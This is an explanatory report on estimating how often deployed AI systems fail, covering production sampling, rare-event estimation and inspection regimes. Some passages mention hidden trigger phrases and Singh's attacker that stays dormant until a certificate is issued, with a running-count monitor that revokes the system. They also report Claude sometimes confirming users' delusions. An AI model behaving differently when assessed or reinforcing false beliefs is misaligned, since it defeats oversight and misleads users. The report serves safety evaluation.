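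## Sampling the real use of an AI system

An AI provider can estimate how often its system fails by sampling production traffic and counting the failures, so it does not have to guess what people will ask. When failures are rare, small counting errors can change the estimate a lot.

### From a definition to a rate

The provider has to define the failure clearly enough for two people to reach the same verdict. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might leave users with false beliefs, or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential and rate each kind from none to severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is a mild case of "reality distortion", while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is a severe one.

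The provider also has to choose what to count, such as users or messages. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages in a week, and ten messages from one person suggest a crisis. That is 0.1% of users but 0.01% of messages. Both figures are correct, so two providers' figures are comparable only if they counted the same thing.

Next, the provider draws conversations at random from a particular service and period. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Their results don't cover businesses that use Claude through the API, and one week in December may not be typical of the year.

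A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest.

The researchers then checked the software against human judgement. The first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any of the scales. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a fairly weak check on the severe cases, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would also pass it. If moderate cases are much more common, that model would greatly overcount the severe ones.

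Google's paper *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a grading model from a different family than the model it grades, where possible. In the Anthropic study, Claude graded Claude, and the two models may miss the same problems.

The measured rate of severe reality distortion was 0.076%, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points in either direction. But that margin doesn't include the grader's mistakes, which could be much larger, and Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as precise.

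### Combining heavily and lightly reviewed conversations

If people have to judge the conversations themselves, the provider can use a classifier to decide where they should look. This is a form of stratified sampling in which the groups, or strata, depend on how suspicious the classifier finds each conversation. Reviewers read a random sample from each stratum, and the provider combines the results:

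- estimated failure rate = Σ *W*ₕ × (*x*ₕ / *n*ₕ)

Here *W*ₕ is the share of all traffic in stratum *h*, *n*ₕ is the number of conversations reviewers read from that stratum, and *x*ₕ is the number of failures they found. Σ means the sum over all strata.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations and a classifier gives 10,000 of them a high score. Reviewers read 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the other 9.99 million.

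| Stratum | Share of traffic | Conversations read | Failures found | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 0.1% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 per million |
| All others | 99.9% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% | 400 per million |

The estimated failure rate is 600 per million, or about 6,000 failures in all. Two thirds of that comes from just two conversations. Each failure in the high-score stratum stands for two in the full traffic, while each one in the other stratum stands for about 2,000. (Anyone who ignored the strata and divided 1,002 failures by 10,000 conversations would get a rate of 10%, which is far too high.)

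The estimate is also very uncertain. Two failures in 5,000 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 50 to 1,440 per million, so the service could have had between 2,500 and 16,400 failures. If the reviewers had missed both, the estimate would have dropped to 200 per million, even though, by the rule of three, the rate in the lightly reviewed stratum could still have been as high as 600 per million.

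The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, is:

- standard error = √( Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ )

where *p*ₕ is the failure rate in the stratum. In the example it comes to about 280 per million. If the reviewers had ignored the classifier and read 10,000 conversations at random, it would have been about 245, so the heavy review of suspicious conversations actually made the estimate slightly worse. The best split for measuring the rate would put about 98% of the reading in the low-score stratum, and would bring the standard error down to about 205.

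However, 10,000 random conversations would contain only about six failures, which gives an engineer very little evidence for understanding and fixing the problem. A provider that wants both random and targeted samples should budget separately for each, as with ENERGY STAR's random and targeted tests.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Each of the three kinds of severe disempowerment potential occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 Claude conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

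Disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. If programmers started using Claude more and nobody else changed their habits, the overall rate would fall even though nobody was safer. A provider that publishes a trend should therefore publish it by topic as well.

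Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied earlier periods using over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the high-risk topics, so a change in topics doesn't fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people giving feedback had changed.

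OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT a few months before Anthropic's study. They appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year:

| What the conversation suggests | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| A possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
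| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly users. Of those users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

These figures measure signs of distress in users, not how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of inadequate responses to difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in production traffic, but doesn't give the rate before or after. It also gives no sample size or margin of error for the figures in the table, and says they may change materially as its methods improve. Measuring these cases is difficult partly because they are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them.

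On a set of deliberately hard test conversations, the same update raised the share of acceptable responses from 27% to 92%. Unacceptable responses fell by almost 90%, compared with 65% in real use. OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that error rates on tests like these don't represent average production traffic.

Expert reviewers don't settle every case either. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's responses were acceptable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A provider can report that disagreement or ask several clinicians to judge each response, but no classifier can match all the clinicians when they disagree.

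OpenAI later measured rates of misbehaviour to check its forecasts for GPT-5.4. These rates are closer to a true failure rate because they measure what the model did rather than the condition of the person using it.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the conversation

A provider can't see what users do after they close the chat, so Sharma and colleagues looked in conversations for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, they had done something that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since a user who regrets sending a message has no particular reason to tell Claude.

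Many of these failures go unreported because the person affected doesn't recognise them. Most users who had acted on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation. Users also gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. A provider that looked only at negative feedback would miss many of these failures.

The study also examined each conversation separately. If somebody slowly comes to rely on Claude for every decision over six months, each conversation may look harmless. Problems can also be missed when a person uses several services. They might ask one chatbot about a medicine and another about a second medicine that is dangerous to take with the first, and neither provider would have any record of a problem.

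Sometimes no single company has a full record of how an AI system is used. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo, a language-learning company that built a product on GPT-4. A company like this receives its users' data. The company running the model also processes that data, but its customers often expect it not to look. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else has any record. A failure rate from a large provider's own service is weak evidence of how often models fail in this kind of use, where people may also have removed the safeguards.

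### Privacy and the outside reviewer

Privacy rules limit what even the provider's own staff can see. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and has a model summarise each group without quoting users. Nobody viewed users' data without permission. These limits protect users but make mistakes harder to notice. During development, the summaries did not always match the conversations.

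The stratified example above assumes that people can read 10,000 private conversations. A provider could ask users for consent or remove identifying details first. But users who agree may have different conversations from those who refuse, and it is hard to remove every detail that could identify somebody from a long conversation about their divorce.

An outside reviewer has to trust the provider, which chooses the definition, the week sampled and the grading software, and can withhold a bad result. Stein and colleagues note that independent researchers often have access only to public sources, and that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. Users can donate their conversations to researchers, as they did for WildChat, but the donors may not be typical users.

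Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the grading model and their rating scales, so another provider could repeat the study on its own traffic. A certification body could go further without reading users' messages. It could write the definitions itself, choose which dates to sample only after they have passed, and have the provider run the analysis on its own computers. It could also open ordinary accounts, hold conversations that contain known failures, and check whether the provider's classifier finds them. This test would expose a weak classifier, as long as the provider couldn't recognise the accounts. It wouldn't prove that the reported rate is right, but it would make a false rate harder to produce.

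### What governments ask of providers

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act covers post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Where relevant, the provider must also consider how the system interacts with other AI systems.

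The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources. Deployers often know things that the provider doesn't. For example, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants knows who got the job and how well they did it. But the article exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities, so the provider of a police system may have much less data to work with.

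Each provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. Article 72 doesn't specify how many conversations or decisions to sample, how to define a failure, or how precise the estimate should be. The European Commission originally had to set out a template and a list of required elements in a binding act by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the duties start for systems on the high-risk list, so providers who want to be ready will probably have to design their monitoring before they see the template.

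The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has studied why monitoring is difficult. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays consistent, how people experience it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects on people.

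Some obstacles affect all six. Validated methods and a common vocabulary are still at an early stage, and AI systems change quickly. Companies share too little about their data, model components and incidents, and incentives inside a company may work against monitoring. Monitoring is also hard to expand quickly, and people who can do it are hard to hire.

Other obstacles are more specific, such as keeping logs across many servers or recognising deceptive behaviour. The experts hadn't settled how often to monitor or how to divide the work between software and human reviewers. The report collects what experts said and does not measure how common each obstacle is, but several also appear in the Anthropic and OpenAI studies.

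### Monitoring medical AI

Hospitals have used AI for years to read scans and predict which patients will get worse, but few of these tools come with a plan for monitoring them in use. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Tools without a plan may still be monitored, but Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

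A medical model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the patients, the equipment or the practice of medicine around it change. This is known as drift. Take a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays:

- The hospital buys a new scanner, so the images look different. This is covariate shift.
- Flu season arrives and more patients have pneumonia, although the disease looks the same on an X-ray. This is label shift.
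- Doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia, so the same image now calls for a different answer. This is concept drift.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing for drift with two statistical tests. The first checks whether data from before and after deployment differ by more than chance would explain. When used only to detect changes in the images, it needs no diagnoses and can run all the time, but it can't show whether the model has become less accurate. The second compares the model's performance before (*M*₀) and after (*M*₁) deployment, and raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that *M*₀ − *M*₁ is greater than τ, the largest drop the hospital will accept.

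The second test is much harder to run because somebody has to find out the right answers. Suppose the model used to catch 90% of pneumonia cases and now catches 85%. A hospital needs about 250 patients with confirmed pneumonia for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If one patient in 50 has pneumonia, finding that many takes about 12,500 X-rays. A drop that affects only one group of patients takes even longer to detect, since the hospital needs enough confirmed cases from that group. Running many tests also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 separate tests a month will produce about five even if nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues therefore suggest methods that limit false alarms across the whole set of tests.

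Their proposal covers only models that make predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. Models that write text are harder to grade. The FDA has awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop, using 1 million exams, a panel of language models that would evaluate AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The agency is still working out its approach. In September 2025 it asked for advice on measuring real-world performance (Crowell & Moring, 2025, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*), and in August 2026 it asked about monitoring again in a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026).

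The most ambitious project so far involves ECRI, an American non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he was looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to measure performance over time, but gives no contract value or timetable.

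*FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) reports that participating hospitals will provide 12 months of data from actual use, and that ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory. The results will appear on a public website. The data come from the hospitals rather than the companies that sell the devices, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of a provider's own sample. A hospital may also learn later whether the AI was right, for instance from a biopsy, whereas no comparable institution sees what happens to the users of a general-purpose chatbot.

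Hospitals that volunteer to have their AI monitored probably manage it better than most, so the project could underestimate failures elsewhere. The participating hospitals will also use only some of the more than 1,600 AI devices that the FDA has authorised. Recruitment runs until March 2027 (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*), so a full year of data from all the participants is unlikely before 2028.

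## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Reviewers who read 10,000 conversations will almost never see a failure that happens once in ten million. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to estimate the rate of such failures from far fewer samples than it would take to observe one. Some make the failure artificially common and then correct for that. Others measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate.

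### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a long-established statistical method in which the tester samples from a distorted version of the system that fails often, and counts each failure as a small fraction of a failure.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Anyone who can see these probabilities can therefore calculate how likely the model was to write a particular reply. Let *p*(*x*) be that probability for reply *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a modified model, called the proposal, writes the same reply. The tester draws *k* replies from the proposal and calculates:

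- estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *h* is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The ratio *p*/*q* is the reply's weight.

Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question with a particular piece of dangerous advice 8 times in a million, and the proposal gives the same reply 20% of the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000008/0.2, or 0.00004. A thousand replies from the proposal contain about 200 failures, so the estimate is 200 × 0.00004/1,000, which is 8 in a million. Its standard error is about 6%, and direct sampling would need about 31 million replies to be as precise.

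Suppose the chatbot also gives a second dangerous reply, 40 times in a million, which the proposal never produces. The true failure rate is 48 per million, but the estimate stays at 8 however many replies the tester draws. Repeated runs would agree closely, so the tester would have no warning of the error.

Importance sampling doesn't help much if the proposal distribution produces the second reply only once in 100,000 tries. That reply has a weight of 4. About 99 runs in 100 never produce it and give an estimate of 8 per million, while the other one gives about 4,000 per million. The estimates are correct on average over many runs, but hardly any single estimate is close to the true rate.

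### The problem as Wu and Hilton set it

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, defined this problem precisely for language models. The tester specifies a model, a probability distribution over its inputs and a yes-or-no property of its output, and must estimate how often the property occurs.

The researchers chose a simple case whose answers they could check. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and the "failure" was that the model predicted one particular token next. The models had one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each of eight distributions. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times.

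Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the token more likely. The other two used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which doesn't require a failing input. The better of those two records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each one into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

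Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but it can't work if nobody can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly reverse this hash, so a search for an input that produces a particular hash would fail, and importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. The probability is easy to calculate, though, by treating the hash as random.

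### Using an altered copy of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later applied importance sampling to whole replies from five safety-trained open-weight models, using an altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution. They first showed that checking only a model's most likely reply can miss most of the requests it sometimes answers harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it replied to each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

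Their proposal is the same model with a vector added to its activations to make harmful replies more likely. They can also blend in the original model's probabilities at each token, so that the proposal can produce every reply the original can. The formula requires this, but the last example shows that a very small chance of producing a reply isn't enough in practice.

The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies and needed only 500 to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, the direct samples used for comparison had 10,000 replies, which would contain only about one such failure on average, so the comparison is weak for the rarest failures.

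Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the proposal by changing the weights of a copy of the model. The training uses a score that rises as the copy gets closer to failing, so it doesn't need examples of the failure, which may be impossible to get. It also limits how much the copy can differ from the original, because otherwise the copy may learn one easy way to fail and miss all the others.

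The method was tested on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, using more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even when the computation for training is included.

The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. A true rate of one in 100 million could come out as one in 6 million or one in 1.6 billion. Such estimates are good enough to decide which of two failures deserves attention first, if their rates are far enough apart, but not to show that a system meets a strict limit.

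### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A deployed AI system receives millions of different queries, and some are much more likely than others to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small set of queries to forecast how likely the worst queries in a much larger set are to cause one.

The researchers start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 even if every reply the tester has seen was harmless. They rank the queries by this probability and look at how fast it grows towards the top of the list. For example, the probability that one query in 1,000 exceeds is roughly the highest to expect among 1,000 queries.

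To extend the pattern, they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

- ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top of the list. If ψ(*n*) is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, the line is:

- ln(1/*n*) = *a* × ψ(*n*) + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores, extend the line to a larger *n*, and convert the result back into a probability. The table shows a simplified example with a line through two measured points.

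| Share of queries that exceed this level | Elicitation probability | −ln *p* | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 100,000 | 9.6 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 8.0 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1.3 in 1,000 | 6.7 | Forecast |

−ln *p* falls by a sixth between the two measured rows, and the forecast assumes it falls by another sixth with each further tenfold increase in queries.

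The same line can be used to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen danger level, or the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply. That chance is 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that the reply to query *i* is a failure and Π is the product over all queries. It can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

For the main test, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, so they didn't count answers that gave the same information in other words.

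The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the new method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

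Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a danger level were better, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

Forecasts like these depend heavily on a few measurements. If the second measured value in the table had been 3 in 100,000, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would have been eight times higher. Fitting ten points reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which queries happen to be in the test set.

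The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They think the method could extend to deployments with billions of queries, since this only requires extending the same line a little further. I would be more cautious, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six orders of magnitude, and a line that is straight over three may bend beyond that.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

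Some methods approach a rare failure gradually. Dorman and colleagues adapted one from statistical physics. It starts with a story written by a language model. A program cuts the story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a rule that favours an unusual property. The researchers repeat this with stronger and weaker preferences, then combine the results to calculate how often the property would occur with no preference.

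They used it to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. The method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4 million direct samples could detect, while generating about as much text. But these estimates were not independently checked, and some changed substantially when the researchers doubled the length of the runs. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which rarely turn an ordinary text into a very different one.

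Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. A tester might start with 1,000 samples, keep the 100 that come closest to failing, and copy these until there are 1,000 again. The tester then varies the copies at random, without letting any fall below the level already reached, and repeats the process. If it takes nine rounds to reach the failure, with one sample in ten surviving each round, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

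In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's test problem. They varied the model's activations rather than its text, because activations can change by very small amounts. The method avoided many of the zero estimates that importance sampling had produced, but some of the activations it reached may not correspond to any text a user could type.

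They also found that the ranking of methods depends on the scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's actual estimate gives the best expected score. Wu and Hilton's rule is proper but fails when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true answers, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's rule also works for zero estimates, and it lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Splitting usually scored best when the two errors counted about equally, but Wu and Hilton's recombination method scored best when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A certification body might reasonably prefer that method, as long as it doesn't present a deliberately cautious figure as its best estimate.

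Even the "true" answers are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a source of diagnostic evidence, not as a means of certification.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that leaves the model unchanged but shifts sampling, partway through writing, toward replies that might fail. Suppose the model has started 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten look as though they might turn toxic. The program pauses the writing, copies those ten until there are 500, and thins the other 990 to 500. The ten had a combined weight of 1%, so each of the 500 copies now has a weight of 1/50,000. After repeating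 this several times, the program estimates the probability of a toxic reply by adding up the weights of the replies that did turn toxic.

The estimate is right on average no matter how badly the program guesses which replies look promising, but bad guesses make the method less efficient. In one test, a small model wrote about 12 toxic stories in a million direct samples. With the best guide, based on the model's activations and later a toxicity score, the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. With the toxicity score alone it was less than half as efficient, and with random groups it was less than a fifth as efficient.

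The gain is small, but this method has an advantage if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more stories counted as failures. Their method's estimates from the old samples were within 15% of the direct-sampling figure. Two methods whose sampling was designed for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely drawn the newly included stories.

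### What the estimates take for granted

All of these methods require a definition of the failure before the final calculation, and most require one before sampling starts. For example, estimating how often a model gives dangerous chemical instructions would not have revealed calculator hacking, a behaviour that OpenAI's audit of simulated conversations could have found before release. A reviewer who reads a random sample of conversations might notice something new.

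These methods estimate how often the detection software flags a reply, rightly or wrongly, so better sampling doesn't remove false alarms. Confirming that a reply contains a certain token is much easier than confirming that its medical advice is dangerous.

The choice of queries can matter as much as the sampling method. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They had more success estimating the risk for many queries and extrapolating from the results, as Jones and colleagues did. But extrapolation works only if future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test it on queries that differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. A provider could reduce the problem by drawing its test queries from recent production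 traffic, although this wouldn't help with a newly discovered attack.

Extrapolation also assumes that risk rises gradually from one query to the next, so that moderately risky queries give some indication of the worst ones. A hidden trigger phrase could break this assumption, because the model might behave perfectly until somebody types the exact phrase. The Claude Code fault that appeared only after an hour idle also gave no gradual rise in risk to extrapolate from.

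A certification body also needs the developer's cooperation to change a model's weights or activations, unless the weights are public. Dorman and colleagues say their method needs only the model's completions, which makes it better suited to outside testing. But it is also the one that found none of the rarest known events in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

### An attacker who waits for the certificate

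All these estimates describe a system whose behaviour doesn't change in response to the certificate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) shows what can happen when the behaviour does change.

Suppose an attacker can alter the information that an AI agent receives from its tools, but waits until the agent has been certified. During the assessment, the assessor sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, and so is just as likely to certify the agent. A larger sample or a better statistical test would not help, because the attack has not yet affected the agent's behavior.

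Singh calculates how much harm this allows. Let *H* be the number of tasks the system performs without inspection after certification, *v* the failure rate under attack and *p* the normal failure rate. If the assessor certifies an unattacked system with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the attacker can cause this many extra failures on average:

- extra failures ≥ *H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ)

With 1,000 tasks, a failure rate of 50% under attack and 1% otherwise, and a 95% chance of certification, an attack would cause about 466 extra failures on average.

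The result holds only if the attacker can leave the system's behaviour completely unchanged during the assessment, knows when the certificate has been issued, and still has access afterwards. The certificate must also be irrevocable, with no further inspection. A more realistic test could catch Volkswagen's cars, but even a perfectly realistic one would not catch this attacker.

Singh tested such attacks in a simulated banking environment, using an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini. After certification, the agent violated its security goals in 96 of 192 tasks under attack, and in none of 191 when the attacker was inactive. Hiding the certificate didn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, a language model controlling the attack had only noisy hints about whether the assessment was still going on. Its average estimate of the chance that certification had happened was 7% during the assessment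 and 74% afterwards.

Continued monitoring helps if it can stop the system. Singh's monitor keeps a running count of failures and permanently revokes the system's permission to operate when there are too many to attribute to chance. In deployments of 24 tasks, it reduced violations from 12 to 3.8 on average, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the current count. It stopped 45 of the 48 attacked deployments and none of the 48 unattacked ones. Part of the reduction came from the agent doing less work, as it completed about 12 tasks on average instead of 24. Among the tasks it carried out, the violation rate fell from 50% to about 31%.

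The mathematical guarantee is much stronger for common failures than for rare ones. With 10,000 tasks, an accepted failure rate of 10% and a 5% risk of a false alarm, Singh's formula limits failures beyond the accepted rate to about 270. An unmonitored attacker who raised the rate to 50% would cause 4,000 extra failures. But for 10 million conversations and an accepted rate of one per million, the formula allows more than a million extra failures, which is too many for the limit to be useful. Each failure must also be reported to the monitor, which can't undo harm that happens before it raises the alarm.

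## Unannounced inspections of factories and AI companies

Tests show how a product behaves. A certification body can also visit the company to check whether it is still making the product that passed. Many of these visits are unannounced so that the company has no time to prepare.

### An inspector at a kettle factory

UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, sends field engineers to factories that put its UL mark on their products. According to UL Solutions' *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, these visits are normally unannounced, and a maker of electrical appliances can usually expect at least four a year.

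A factory that makes kettles certified by UL Solutions must give UL's field engineers immediate access, whenever it is operating, to any area where it makes, finishes, stores or tests the kettles. An engineer picks kettles at random and compares them with a document that describes the construction UL approved. If necessary, the factory has to take a kettle apart so that the engineer can check, for example, that the thermostat is the approved model. The factory must also have records that trace such parts to their source.

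The engineer then reviews the factory's own testing. Staff must test the right number of kettles, perform the tests correctly, keep up-to-date records and calibrate their instruments on schedule. For some products, the engineer also selects samples for a UL laboratory. The factory usually packs and sends these itself, which could let it swap them, but in most cases the engineer tags each set first.

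If the thermostat is the wrong model, the engineer records this in a variation notice, the form UL uses for every nonconformity. The manufacturer can correct the kettles, remove the UL mark from them or scrap them. To keep using the new thermostat, the manufacturer has to ask UL to evaluate it, and ships any kettles in the meantime at its own risk. UL (2014) also tells manufacturers to look for the cause, which may be, for instance, that the purchasing department never learned which model UL had approved.

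### What inspectors found in body armour

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), part of the US Department of Justice, sets a standard for police body armour and lists the models that meet it. Its programme used to test only samples that manufacturers supplied before production. The programme added surprise inspections in 2010, some years after vests had failed in police use.

The National Institute of Justice's *Ballistic Body Armor* (2013) describes how unannounced inspections of body armour factories work. Each month, programme staff list the models that nobody has inspected in the past ten months. An independent inspector visits the factory without notice and picks two newly made vests of each model at random. A laboratory shoots at the vests, and programme staff compare their construction with that of the original samples.

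From September 2010 to August 2012, inspectors visited 90 manufacturing locations in five countries, and laboratories tested 222 vest models. Vests of five models let several bullets through, and the manufacturers replaced more than 1,750 vests already in use. The comparison of construction found eight models with major changes that could affect protection and 33 with minor changes that would not. One model had a different number of layers, and another had a cover that let water reach the protective panel.

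Comparing construction is especially useful when the sample is only two vests. A vest with too few layers may still stop every bullet the laboratory fires at it, but anyone who opens it can count the layers.

By September 2017, inspectors had made 312 inspections and sampled 898 models, according to the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) article *Follow-up Inspection and Testing Program Helps Stop Potential Armor Issues*. They had found 79 variations in construction, and NIJ had removed 22 models from its list because of the inspections. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the rate of variations fell from about 18% of models in the first two years to about 6% afterwards. Manufacturers may have become more careful, but the later total may also leave out some minor changes.

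### Eight announced visits to PIP

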